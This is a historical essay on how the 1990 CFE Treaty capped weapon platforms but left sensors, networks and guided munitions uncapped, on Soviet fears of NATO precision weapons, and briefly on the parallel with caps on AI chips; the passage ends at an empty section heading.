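# Force multipliers outside the CFE Treaty's ceilings, and the parallel with caps on AI chips

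## What did the CFE Treaty count, and what did it leave out?

Sixteen NATO members and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, led by the Soviet Union, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty set equal ceilings for the two groups on five kinds of heavy weapon between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It set no ceiling on ammunition for these weapons, on most of the sensors that found their targets, or on the communications and command systems that directed them.

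The preamble to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) lists three aims: a stable balance of forces at lower levels, an end to disparities that endangered stability, and, "as a matter of high priority", the removal of any capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. In the *Letter of Transmittal* (White House, 1991), President George H. W. Bush told the Senate that the reductions would eliminate a Soviet numerical advantage more than 40 years old. The State Department's analysis, sent with the letter, uses the three aims as the measure of the treaty's success. The signatories could not directly measure the ability to attack, so they counted weapons instead.

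An early analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, estimated that the Warsaw Pact would have to destroy more than 34,600 weapons under the treaty. By May 1996 the parties had removed more than 58,000 pieces of equipment from their forces, according to the review conference document that follows the State Department's copy of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. The treaty is now defunct, though Simonet (2025) suggests that its definitions and categories could serve as a model for a ceasefire in Ukraine.

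### The ceilings

The main limits applied to each group of states as a whole. Another rule limited any single state to about a third of the total allowed to both groups combined. In practice, this rule affected only the Soviet Union.

| Category | Ceiling for each group | Of which in active units | Ceiling for any one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
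| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

Ground weapons above the limit for active units had to be kept in fenced storage sites, and a state had to give 42 days' notice before removing them, except for maintenance. The treaty also set lower limits for zones within Europe, to prevent a build-up of ground forces in the centre or on the flanks. Aircraft and helicopters had no zone limits because they move too easily for such limits to be practical.

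The five categories together are the treaty-limited equipment. They are all platforms, meaning vehicles, guns, aircraft or helicopters that carry or fire weapons, and the treaty counted these platforms against its ceilings. It could have counted something else, such as soldiers. Earlier talks in Vienna, the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks, had tried for about 15 years to limit soldiers and ended in February 1989 without workable or verifiable limits. The CFE negotiators also discussed limits on personnel, then left them for later talks.

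A count of platforms does not capture force multipliers, meaning anything that raises the military effect of each platform without adding platforms. Examples include a better shell, a radar that shows a gun crew where to aim, and a radio network that gets a target's position to the crew while the target is still worth firing at.

### How a weapon qualified

Most of the definitions in Article II use features an inspector could see or measure. A battle tank is a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 mm calibre with a full 360-degree traverse. Wheeled vehicles entering service later would also count if they met the other criteria. Unladen weight excludes fuel, crew, ammunition and removable reactive armour, the explosive blocks fixed to a tank's hull to blunt an incoming warhead.

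The treaty defined artillery as guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm calibre or more. The ceiling therefore excluded smaller mortars, including the common 81 mm type. Negotiators also left out one Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun because, although it could fire indirectly, it was inaccurate against targets its crew could not see. Accuracy thus occasionally decided whether a weapon counted, but a more accurate weapon never counted for more.

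For armoured combat vehicles, the negotiators did make a rough distinction of quality, dividing them into three types. An armoured personnel carrier transports an infantry squad and normally has a weapon of less than 20 mm. An armoured infantry fighting vehicle transports a squad and has a cannon of at least 20 mm and "sometimes" an anti-tank missile launcher, which made no difference to the count. A heavy armament combat vehicle has a gun of at least 75 mm but does not qualify as a tank. Each group could have up to 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, of which no more than 18,000 could be of the two more heavily armed types, and no more than 1,500 of those could be heavy armament combat vehicles.

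The treaty defines combat aircraft as fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft with the weapons and equipment to engage targets. The definition has no threshold for range, payload or bombing accuracy.

Equipment that met one of the treaty's definitions counted, whichever part of the state owned it, unless one of seven exceptions applied. The exceptions include weapons still being manufactured, held in historical collections or awaiting export, and some lighter vehicles held by internal security forces. After signing, the Soviet Union argued that tanks, armoured vehicles and guns belonging to its naval infantry, coastal defence, rocket and civil defence forces should not count. This delayed ratification for several months, until the Soviet Union accepted a binding compromise, according to *Article III*, a part of the State Department's analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists.

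### Old and new counted the same

A protocol to the treaty lists every type of weapon that counted in 1990, and each weapon counted as one item against a ceiling, whatever its age. The tanks include the American M-1 and the Soviet T-80, then among the most modern in service, and the T-34 of the Second World War. The artillery list includes both a Škoda howitzer with the model years 1914/1934 and the Smerch, a 300 mm rocket launcher.

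The treaty also counted upgraded models the same way as older ones. *Article XXII*, a State Department text published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a "type rule" under which every model of a listed type counts as that type. In its example, the protocol's single entry for the American M-60 tank covers both the M-60A1 and the later M-60A3, which had a laser rangefinder and a ballistic computer. The technical data that states exchanged were also sparse. They gave a tank's type, national name, gun calibre and unladen weight, but only the type and name of an aircraft.

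The negotiators expected technology to change. They put a general description of a tank above the numerical criteria so that the treaty's standing committee, the Joint Consultative Group, could deal with new designs. If a state fielded a more capable vehicle with a gun smaller than 75 mm, the committee could agree by consensus to change the criteria and count it as a tank, though each vehicle would still count as only one tank, however capable it was.

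A state at its ceiling could therefore gain strength by replacing old weapons with new ones, and the treaty made room for this. Article IX let a state take a limited number of weapons out of service and bring in replacements before destroying the old ones. According to the State Department text published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Article IX*, the article was meant to help states modernise when they were at or near their limits. NATO also planned to make its required reductions by destroying its oldest equipment, which would raise the average quality of what remained. A White House fact sheet accompanying the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1990) describes a process called "cascading", in which members with newer weapons would pass some of them to allies with older ones. The United States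 would transfer about 2,000 pieces and would not have to destroy any of its own.

### Partial exceptions

Some force multipliers did help determine whether a platform counted under the treaty, and one type of supporting equipment had its own limit.

The clearest case is the attack helicopter. To count as one, a helicopter had to be able to fire guided weapons and have an integrated fire control and aiming system for them. A helicopter with only guns and unguided rockets was a "combat support helicopter", and these had no ceiling. According to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a state could move a multi-purpose attack helicopter into this class by removing its guided-weapon mountings and fire control system, including the wiring, and then certifying the result. The helicopter could keep its guns. States could not reclassify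 specialised types such as the American Apache and the Soviet Mi-24 this way. Among attack helicopters, an Apache and a light Gazelle each counted as one, regardless of the number or quality of their missiles.

Reconnaissance and electronic-warfare aircraft counted if they were versions of an armed type. A reconnaissance F-4 used up one place under the ceiling, the same as a bomb-carrying F-4, however many other aircraft its pictures or jamming might help. To reclassify certain combat-capable trainers as unarmed, a state had to remove their reconnaissance and electronic-warfare systems, including antennae, along with their weapon mountings and aiming equipment. By contrast, the treaty exempted up to 100 Soviet Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters with equipment for reconnaissance, spotting, or chemical, biological and radiological sampling from the attack helicopter ceiling.

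The treaty limited armoured bridge-layers separately. These vehicles are force multipliers because they carry a folding bridge and lay it across a stream or gully so that tanks can keep moving. Article XI allowed each group 740 of them in active units. The State Department justified the limit on the grounds that bridge-layers speed up large-scale offensive action. The limit was looser than those on the five main categories, since a group could own any number of bridge-layers if it kept the surplus in storage.

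### What had no ceiling

The treaty set no limit on munitions, including shells, bombs, rockets and missiles, whether guided or unguided. A rocket launcher counted as one piece of artillery regardless of what it fired or how many reloads it had.

Anti-tank missiles that infantry carry had no ceiling either, because they fit none of the five categories, and neither did many of the vehicles that carried such missiles. The protocol separately lists "look-alikes", which are vehicles built on the same chassis as a personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle that have no gun of 20 mm or more and cannot transport an infantry squad. The list includes versions of the American M113 with MILAN and TOW anti-tank missiles. States had to declare these vehicles and open them to inspection, but could have any number. Replacing the squad's seats with missiles could therefore exempt a vehicle from the ceiling.

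The MT-LB, a Soviet tracked carrier that often towed anti-tank guns, shows how much those seats affected the count. The Soviet Union agreed to convert many of them into look-alikes by removing the seating on the left-hand side and welding ammunition racks in its place. It reported 10,200 MT-LBs at signature, and only 1,300 of them counted.

The treaty had no category for ground radars, and the vehicles that carried them could also be classed as look-alikes. The list includes a version of the German Fuchs with the RASIT battlefield radar, one for electronic warfare and one that served as a command post. The negotiators identified these vehicles by name and left them outside the limit, so they plainly knew about such equipment.

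Under the rule on reconnaissance versions, the treaty's definition covered an unarmed surveillance aircraft only if other versions of that aircraft were armed. NATO's E-3, a radar aircraft built on an airliner's airframe, is not among the listed types. Land-based naval combat aircraft were also outside the treaty. A separate political declaration limited them to 430 for each group, not counting maritime patrol aircraft.

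Whether the treaty's ceilings covered a drone depends on whether it carried weapons. The 1990 list of combat aircraft includes no drones, and an unarmed reconnaissance drone with no armed version would not meet the treaty's definition of a combat aircraft. But the definition does not require a pilot on board, and according to the State Department's analysis, the ceilings also apply to weapons developed later. A fixed-wing drone armed with missiles would therefore seem to count.

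The treaty omitted communications and command systems most completely. Each state had to tell the others how it organised its forces, naming its units and their superior headquarters down to the level of a brigade or regiment. But the treaty did not limit the radios, data links or computers that connected them, so it did not limit how quickly one unit could attack a target that another had sighted.

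Anyone drafting a cap on AI chips must also choose what to count. If the cap counts only chips, it doesn't limit the links between them, the memory attached to them or the algorithms that run on them.

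## How do sensors, networks and guided weapons multiply the effect of the same guns and aircraft?

A howitzer crew usually fires at targets it cannot see. Its shells achieve little unless someone else finds a target, works out its position and tells the crew before the target moves. Soviet military writers of the 1980s used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for a system that would do all this quickly by linking sensors, an automated command system and long-range precision weapons.

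Vego's *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (1990), written for the US Army, describes the recce-strike complex using unclassified Soviet, East German and Western publications. Soviet authors wrote about American systems of this kind but never directly about their own, so Vego had to infer some of what Soviet forces were building. He lists four components: an automated system that finds targets and directs weapons to them, a mobile control centre on the ground, precise weapons, and equipment that determines the complex's own position. A complex needs the positioning equipment because a launcher aimed at map coordinates will miss if its crew has the launcher's position wrong. Commanders would assemble a complex for each task from whatever aircraft, radars and launchers it required, rather than keep one as a permanent unit, and a single radar could serve two complexes at once.

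Soviet writers also distinguished reconnaissance-fire complexes, which used guns and multiple rocket launchers, from reconnaissance-strike complexes, which used aircraft and missiles. Division-level weapons would reach targets about 50 km away, and those of larger formations would reach 200 to 300 km. One class of complex extended to about 500 km beyond the front.

### From detection to impact

The first step is finding targets. Soviet writers expected aircraft to supply up to 80% of the information needed for combat, and Vego reports that two Soviet aircraft types had radar that could search up to 150 km behind enemy lines. Ground units listened for radio transmissions and used radar to trace shells back to the guns that fired them.

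Locating a target precisely is harder than detecting it. A Soviet radio direction finder gave a bearing accurate to 2 or 3 degrees. At 40 km, that is an error of 1.4 to 2.1 km to either side, which is far too much for aiming a gun. Electronic sensors on aircraft had errors of 30 to 300 metres.

The data must then reach the control centre. With film cameras this could be the slowest step, because the film might not be ready until three hours after the aircraft landed. Some Soviet aircraft also had a data link that sent television and radar images to the ground with almost no delay.

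At the control centre, a computer helps match the target with a suitable weapon and calculates how to aim it. The crew fires, and if the weapon is a precision-guided munition, it steers itself or an operator steers it to the target. Guidance corrects some of the error from the earlier steps.

Previously, reconnaissance aircraft had to look at a target twice, once before planners drew up the attack and again just before it, in case the target had moved. A complex was supposed to strike soon enough after detection to make the second look unnecessary. Vego gives a goal of no more than 6 to 10 minutes from identification to destruction, and says that artillery fire could arrive after 2 minutes in good conditions. His figures come from a 1987 West German article and are goals for the system, not test results.

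Minutes matter because the target keeps moving. A column of vehicles moving at 20 km/h travels 2 to 3.3 km in 6 to 10 minutes, 20 km in an hour, and 60 km in the three hours that film might take. If it could have gone in any direction, the area to search is about 35 square kilometres after 10 minutes and about 1,260 after an hour. Roads limit where the column can go, but the longer delay still leaves many more places to look.

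Even 6 minutes is too long if the crew aims at the column's last known position. *Technology Issues* (1987), a chapter of the US Office of Technology Assessment's study of new weapons for NATO, estimates that a missile must come within about 100 metres of its target before it releases submunitions, the small weapons that do the damage. At 20 km/h, a column covers 100 metres in 18 seconds. The crew therefore has to predict where the column will be, or someone has to send the missile a new position during its flight.

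### The arithmetic of a strike

A simple product gives the number of targets that a force can expect to destroy:

Expected kills = platforms × shots per platform × chance of finding a target × chance it is still there × chance of a hit

The table compares two forces with the same number of launchers. A "hit" means one that disables the target. The numbers are illustrative, and only the older force's chance of a hit has a basis in published data.

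| Factor | Older force | Networked force with guided weapons | CFE ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Shots per platform | 4 | 4 | No |
| Chance of finding a target | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |
| Chance it is still there | 0.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Chance of a hit | 0.05 | 0.4 | No |
| Expected kills | 1.8 | 76.8 | No |

With the same 100 launchers, the second force destroys about 43 times as many targets, so the older force would need almost 4,300 launchers to match it. A ceiling on platforms limits only the first factor, the number of launchers. If a treaty halved the second force to 50 launchers, it would still destroy about 38 targets, more than 20 times as many as the older force with all 100.

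The formula ignores the possibility that two missiles may hit the same tank, or that one missile that releases many submunitions may destroy several. It also treats the chances as independent, although a radar that finds more targets usually locates them more accurately too.

The figure of 0.05 comes from data in *Technology Issues* on cluster weapons, which scatter small unguided bomblets. They typically dropped one bomblet per 20 square metres. The part of a tank's top that a bomblet could penetrate might be as small as one square metre, so the chance of hitting it was about 1 in 20. Dropping more bomblets was a poor solution, because most would fall on the empty ground between tanks.

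Engineers were working on two ways to improve the odds of hitting a tank. A sensor-fuzed submunition, such as the American Skeet, uses an infrared sensor to find the tank's hot engine and fires a metal slug down through the thin armour on top. A terminally guided submunition uses fins to steer itself into the tank.

The bombing of a bridge in North Vietnam had already shown how much difference guidance could make. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States flew 871 sorties against the "Dragon's Jaw" and lost eleven aircraft, but did only superficial damage. Aircraft with laser-guided bombs later destroyed it. The bridge could not move and its location was known, so the main change was a higher chance of a hit.

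The Office of Technology Assessment expected guidance to achieve the same result with fewer rounds or sorties, but guided submunitions were expensive. It put the cost of a 1,000-pound load at about $20,000 for bomblets, $200,000 for sensor-fuzed submunitions and $1 million for terminally guided ones. On munitions prices alone, a sensor-fuzed load would have to disable ten times as many vehicles as a load of bomblets to be worth buying. It would compare better if flying fewer sorties also meant losing fewer aircraft. The *Summary* (1987) of the office's study left it to the armed services to estimate how many munitions NATO needed.

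### NATO's plan to attack the second wave

Soviet plans for a war in Europe gave NATO a reason to want such weapons. Massed troops are an easy target for a nuclear weapon, so the Soviet army intended to spread its forces out in several waves and concentrate them only at the front, according to the history *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*. The later waves would have to travel a long way by road and rail before they could fight.

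NATO's concept of follow-on forces attack was to strike these waves on their way to the front with aircraft, artillery, rockets and missiles. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had warned that within days of a Soviet attack he would have to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons, and he wanted stronger conventional defences as an alternative. *Principal Findings* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1987) says NATO's members endorsed the concept in general terms in November 1984. Geography was another argument for it, because NATO could not easily move its divisions sideways along the front to meet a concentrated attack but could redirect aircraft and long-range missiles.

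The office concluded that NATO would need complete "packages" of sensors, data processing, platforms, munitions, and systems to protect the aircraft involved. If any piece was missing, the rest might be of little use.

The *Summary* gives two examples of how much the other pieces could add. The US Army was buying the Multiple Launch Rocket System, whose rockets reached about 30 km, and planned to use the same launcher for a new ballistic missile, ATACMS, with a range of well over 100 km. The US Air Force was buying a navigation and targeting system called LANTIRN so that its F-16s could attack effectively at night. Neither the missile nor the targeting system would add to the CFE count.

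### Assault Breaker, JSTARS and PLSS

Assault Breaker was the first programme that tried to combine sensors, networks and guided weapons. William Perry, then head of research at the Pentagon, told the Senate in 1978 that guided weapons could spare the United States from having to compete with the Soviet Union "tank for tank". The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had begun studies the year before, according to Parsch's *Assault Breaker* (2003). An aircraft with a radar called Pave Mover would track a tank column behind the front and guide a ground-launched missile towards it, and the missile would release terminally guided submunitions over the column. DARPA's own account, also titled *Assault Breaker*, describes four years of work that laid the foundation for several later weapons.

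The test results were more modest. *Technology Issues* has a table of 14 flight tests of two competing missiles, taken from a 1985 article by the defence analyst Steven Canby. The table divides the mission into 15 functions, from finding the target by radar to hitting several vehicles. All 14 missiles launched successfully, but no test completed all 15 functions. In three tests, every function the engineers tried worked, but they did not try all 15.

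In the Assault Breaker tests, submunitions succeeded against a single target in two of five attempts and against several targets in one of three. The engineers never tested an attack on moving vehicles, although moving columns were the reason for the programme. No test combined successful radar tracking with a successful submunition attack. The successful demonstrations took place in clear weather, against plain backgrounds and with targets that gave off extra heat. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the programme had shown the basic technology to be feasible, but not what a reliable complete system would cost.

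Pave Mover developed into JSTARS, the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System. Its radar, carried on a modified Boeing 707, was designed to detect moving vehicles over a wide area and send their positions to command centres or directly to missile launchers and attack aircraft. In the formula, it would raise both the chance of finding a target and the chance that the target was still there. Like NATO's E-3, it would fall outside the CFE ceilings.

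The Precision Location Strike System, or PLSS, was designed to locate the radars of Soviet air defences, which threatened both NATO's attack aircraft and JSTARS. Three TR-1 reconnaissance aircraft would pick up a radar's signals and relay them to a ground station, which would calculate the radar's position. The Office of Technology Assessment found that PLSS could locate more radars per hour, and more accurately, than all the other American systems reporting to Europe combined. But it had been unreliable, had missed its target for accuracy and sometimes reported one radar as several. The Air Force decided that it was no longer worth the cost, and in the 1987 budget Congress refused money to buy it, leaving $20 million for further development.

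### What NATO had by 1990

In March 1987, the rocket launchers, the F-15E attack aircraft and improved bomblets were in production. The bomblets worked against trucks and most armoured vehicles other than tanks. JSTARS, ATACMS and the anti-tank submunitions were still in development.

Progress after that was slow, especially on the submunitions. The Office of Technology Assessment had thought the guided warhead for the rocket launcher could be in production in the early 1990s. *Defense Acquisition Programs*, by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, listed the next major decision on it for January 1992. The Army did not expect to start producing SADARM, a sensor-fuzed submunition for artillery, until about 1994. Because of its cost, the Air Force abandoned a "smart" mine that could attack tanks from a distance. Since 1978, the estimated cost of Aquila, a small reconnaissance drone,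 had quadrupled, and the Army had halved the number it planned to buy.

When the CFE Treaty was signed, NATO had many of the launchers and aircraft that the concept required, and good weapons against fixed targets such as bridges. It still lacked the radar aircraft and submunitions it needed to destroy moving tank columns.

### Cost, countermeasures and fragile links

Critics doubted that NATO could afford enough of these weapons to matter. The Warsaw Pact had hundreds of thousands of vehicles in Eastern Europe, including tens of thousands of armoured combat vehicles. When money was short, armed forces tended to cut munitions first, because munitions are less glamorous than aircraft. Some Europeans thought it more efficient to wait until the enemy came within range of cheaper weapons. American and NATO officers also expected to have few aircraft to spare for follow-on forces attack in the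 first days of a war, when defending NATO's own airspace would come first.

The other side could also try to fool the submunitions. According to *Technology Issues*, nets and fresh foliage could hide a tank from simple sensors, and towns produced so many confusing signals that attacking vehicles there would be very difficult. Low cloud, which is common in central Europe, interfered with infrared sensors. A decoy could imitate the heat of a tank's engine with about a kilowatt of power, which a small bottle of propane could supply for several hours. Engineers could respond by combining two kinds of sensor, but this made each submunition more expensive.

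These countermeasures also had drawbacks for the attacker. Drivers who spread out, or stop whenever the weather clears, arrive later. Heavier armour requires a larger engine and more fuel. A countermeasure could therefore help NATO even when it saved the tank, if it slowed the advance enough.

The links between sensors and weapons were probably the weakest point. Because the formula multiplies the stages together, a failure at any one of them can reduce the result to almost nothing. Critics said ATACMS would be nearly useless against moving targets if the enemy interrupted the rapid sequence of observation, transmission and launch, though the missile's supporters thought this was exaggerated. Aircraft depended less on the link, since a pilot who arrived with old information could look for the column himself.

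JSTARS was a large, conspicuous aircraft. Opponents argued that it would have to stay too far behind the front to see much of value, while supporters called it "survivable but not immortal". The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the aircraft would have to fly further back than planned, but that its value would decline slowly with distance. It could still watch the area just behind the front, where events would move fastest.

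The Soviet Union had the same problem, but worse, and its theory was well ahead of what its forces could do. Vego reports that it had hardly any broad computer networks, and that its manufacturers guaranteed minicomputers to run for only 200 hours without an error, compared with a world standard of 20,000 to 40,000. He thought that Soviet computing was about five years behind the West's, and that senior commanders' reluctance to delegate might be an even more serious weakness.

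## What did Soviet commanders fear about NATO's technology?

Assault Breaker never worked as a complete system, but Soviet officers took it seriously. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* cites American sources who thought Soviet analysts who studied the tests gave the US military far more credit than it deserved.

Soviet commanders were worried about NATO's technology before NATO decided to adopt follow-on forces attack. In 1978 Soviet military intelligence warned that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise, and it paid particular attention to weapons that could strike the second wave of an advancing army. From that year, Soviet military journals published more articles than ever before on Western sensors, long-range weapons and automated command. By early 1980 the articles showed a clear understanding of what NATO could do by combining the three. The Warsaw Pact's defence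 ministers came to see these developments as even more ominous than the arrival of nuclear weapons had been.

### Ogarkov's warning

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, made the argument most forcefully. In *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, a study for an American research centre, FitzGerald (1986) reviewed Ogarkov's published writings and found that he was pressing the armed forces to adopt new technology as early as 1971. In 1981 Ogarkov wrote that the main weapons systems now changed every 10 to 12 years, and that methods of fighting had to keep up.

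Ogarkov's view of nuclear weapons made the matter more urgent. He wrote in 1983 that a defender would always have enough nuclear weapons left to retaliate, so only "suicides" would gamble on striking first. He also thought it impossible to keep a nuclear war limited. He said a conventional war "could" become nuclear, which implied that it might not. FitzGerald concludes that from about 1977 the Soviet Union made the ability to fight an entirely conventional war a long-term goal. The quality of conventional weapons would matter far more in such a war than in one that soon turned nuclear.

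On 9 May 1984, the army newspaper Red Star published an interview in which Ogarkov said that the development of conventional weapons was "making them almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) traces the same idea through Ogarkov's 1985 book, *History Teaches Vigilance*, where he wrote that the United States was doing wide-scale research to bring conventional weapons close to nuclear ones in effectiveness. He also dropped his charge, made repeatedly since 1979, that the United States relied mainly on nuclear weapons.

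Other senior officers agreed with much of this. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who succeeded Ogarkov as chief of the General Staff, wrote in early 1985 that the certainty of nuclear retaliation had led the "probable opponent" to concentrate on conventional weapons with greater power, range and accuracy. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, commander of the Warsaw Pact's joint forces, warned in 1984 that NATO meant to defeat the Pact's armies at the start of a war without using nuclear weapons. Colonel-General Makhmut Gareyev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, called NATO's precision weapons part of a "turning point" in military science. In a 1985 book, he declared that many of the central ideas in *Military Strategy*, the standard Soviet work of the 1960s, were obsolete.

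Kulikov did not consistently share Ogarkov's view of escalation. In the same 1984 article, he wrote that a new world war would end in nuclear catastrophe whatever weapons it began with. If he was right, guided weapons could decide only the war's opening phase.

The Soviet leadership removed Ogarkov from the General Staff in September 1984 and gave him a command in Poland. Many Western analysts thought he lost his post because he had demanded new technology, but FitzGerald found no evidence that Soviet officers disagreed about the technology. According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, Ogarkov's proposals for reform lost support because he had quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over the invasion of Afghanistan, procurement and other policies.

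### Strikes through the whole depth

Soviet writers often called follow-on forces attack the "Rogers Plan", and made little distinction between it and AirLand Battle, a US Army doctrine that combined long-range strikes with ground attacks. They expected both to involve strikes throughout the whole depth of the Warsaw Pact's forces.

The writers differed on how far that depth extended. Kulikov meant the second wave and the reserves behind it. Ogarkov said in 1984 that the growing range of conventional weapons could draw an entire country into the fighting at once. Major-General V. Makarevskiy wrote in 1986 that medium-range missiles with conventional warheads could fly up to 2,500 km, far enough to reach Moscow from West Germany.

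In 1984, Major-General F. Gontar's list of NATO's likely targets included troops, airfields, command posts, communications and Soviet nuclear missiles. According to a 1983 article in Foreign Military Review, a Soviet journal about other countries' forces, NATO's first operation would have the same aims in a conventional war as in a nuclear one, beginning with destroying its opponent's nuclear weapons.

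An attack of this kind would force a government either to fire its nuclear weapons early or to wait and risk losing them to an enemy that had not used any. FitzGerald describes this "use-them-or-lose-them" dilemma from NATO's side, because Soviet missiles were also becoming more accurate, but the Soviet Union would have faced it too.

Guided weapons also made surprise easier. Gunners with ordinary shells often fire ranging shots to correct their aim, which warns the target. V. Kuznetsov pointed out in Red Star in 1986 that precision weapons did not need ranging shots. He added that they would avoid the political complications of nuclear weapons and would not contaminate ground that the attacker's own troops had to cross.

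At a closed meeting in November 1987, the Soviet defence minister, General Dmitri Yazov, told the other Warsaw Pact ministers that a cruise missile could carry up to 500 kg of conventional explosive and land within 10 to 20 metres of its target, which might be a dam, a chemical factory or a nuclear power plant. He said Europe had 100 to 150 nuclear power plants. The Chernobyl accident had contaminated large areas the year before, and Yazov asked whether destroying such plants would not amount to nuclear war. *Letter, Heinz Kessler to Comrade Erich Honecker* (Kessler, 1987), sent by East Germany's defence minister to the country's leader, summarises the speech.

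He also admitted that the Pact had not worked out how to protect defending troops from precision weapons. Six months earlier, the Pact had adopted a doctrine it described as strictly defensive, and its armies now planned to hold a line near the border. The new doctrine did not remove the problem, because dug-in troops are harder to spot than a moving column but stay in place once an enemy has located them.

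### An economy that could not keep up

To match these weapons, the Soviet Union needed better electronics and the money to buy them in quantity. Ogarkov apparently doubted that it could manage this. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* quotes the American journalist and former official Leslie Gelb, who recalled in 1992 that Ogarkov had told him the Soviet Union could not equal the quality of American arms "for a generation or two", because modern weapons depended on computers. In RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011), Gelb dated the conversation to March 1983 and remembered Ogarkov saying that the West had won the Cold War.

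Both accounts rest on one man's memory of a mostly off-the-record talk, but they fit Ogarkov's published complaint in the mid-1980s that there were not yet enough of the new weapons. Some American observers also saw computers as the Soviet weak point. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* (1988) said that the Soviet Union had caught up or was closing the gap in many military technologies but remained well behind in computing.

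At the November 1987 meeting, the ministers spoke about money as much as about weapons. Yazov said that NATO countries had higher national incomes, and that guided shells and bombs cost too much for any one Pact state to develop alone. Kessler said that re-equipping a fighter squadron cost 14 times as much as it had in the early 1970s. He did not expect the share of national income spent on defence to rise much, if at all, so higher prices would mean fewer modern weapons. Shortages of spare parts were already reducing the readiness of East Germany's existing weapons.

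### How much of the alarm was real?

Soviet articles about NATO are imperfect evidence of what their authors feared. Vego found that these authors avoided writing directly about Soviet systems, and FitzGerald warns that they often used "U.S. doctrine" as a stand-in for present or planned Soviet doctrine. An article on how NATO would destroy Soviet airfields might therefore also describe how its author wanted to destroy NATO's.

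General Vladimir Lobov, a Soviet authority on military deception, accused Western planners of trying to exploit surprise. But Kipp (1990), in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization*, notes that lecturers at the Soviet General Staff's academy had taught in the mid-1970s that a Soviet offensive would open with surprise mass strikes on airfields, with nuclear-armed aircraft as the highest-priority targets.

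Alarm could also help the military get money. In May 1988 Shakhnazarov, an aide to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, criticised a report in which Kulikov argued that the danger of war in Europe was rising. Only five months earlier, the Soviet Union and the United States had signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. In *Comments on the Report of V.G. Kulikov* (Shakhnazarov, 1988), he found Kulikov's arguments unconvincing but saw that they "effectively" justified a military build-up. Kulikov had proposed to re-equip every branch of the armed forces but did not give the cost.

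Public warnings also had a diplomatic use, because they might persuade Western voters and governments that the new weapons were dangerous and should be delayed.

Some of the fear was nevertheless genuine. Secret Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use its autumn 1983 exercises as cover for a first strike. They feared attack in general, so the documents reveal little about their view of guided weapons.

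Soviet exercises are more direct evidence, because they took time and money and had little value as propaganda. According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, the Zapad-83 manoeuvres trained troops for a war in which both sides had precision weapons, and one of the tasks was to defend against NATO's. In large exercises from 1984, troops also practised defence across a whole theatre of war. But troops in Zapad-83 also rehearsed using Soviet reconnaissance-strike complexes, so the General Staff evidently saw the technology as an opportunity as well as a threat.

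Precision weapons remained an important subject in the General Staff's journal, *Military Thought*. *Advanced conventional munitions and Moscow's defensive force posture* (FitzGerald, 1990) cites a 1986 article from the journal on protecting troops from these weapons and another from 1989, the year the CFE talks began, on the meaning of "high-precision weapons".

### The ministers' meeting of July 1988

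The Pact's defence ministers met in Warsaw on 15 July 1988 and discussed how to publish figures on their forces. The *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), from the German military archives, gives Yazov's private view of the balance.

Yazov considered the two alliances roughly equal. The Pact had about 30,000 more tanks, but NATO's were better. The Pact also had more launchers for non-nuclear tactical missiles and a lead in artillery of about 1.2 to 1. The United States had more aircraft, and its superiority in helicopters and anti-tank weapons made up for the Pact's lead in tanks and artillery. He offered no calculation to support this. He complained that the Americans "put quantity first", and that NATO wanted the Pact to correct its surplus on land but would not negotiate over attack aircraft, helicopters or navies.

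A claim of overall balance suited the Pact's bargaining position, which is a reason to treat it with caution. But Yazov probably told his colleagues the truth about the numbers. He urged them to publish exact figures because the West already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, and would expose a lie.

Florian Siwicki, the Polish minister, summed up the meeting by saying that the quality of the allied armies' equipment was a problem and that the Pact must reach parity in the quality of its technology. He also warned that NATO could turn research into production more quickly. An abridged version on the web, *Arms Reductions and the Warsaw Pact*, leaves out Siwicki's name, so his words appear to come from General Anatoly Gribkov, the chief of staff of the Pact's joint forces. Gribkov himself spoke about the published data, the revision of war plans and the pace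 of reorganisation.

Yazov's list of Western advantages included aircraft, attack helicopters, infantry anti-tank missiles and the quality of the tanks. The 1990 treaty would cap the aircraft and helicopters, but not the missiles or tank quality.

### Why give up the lead in numbers?

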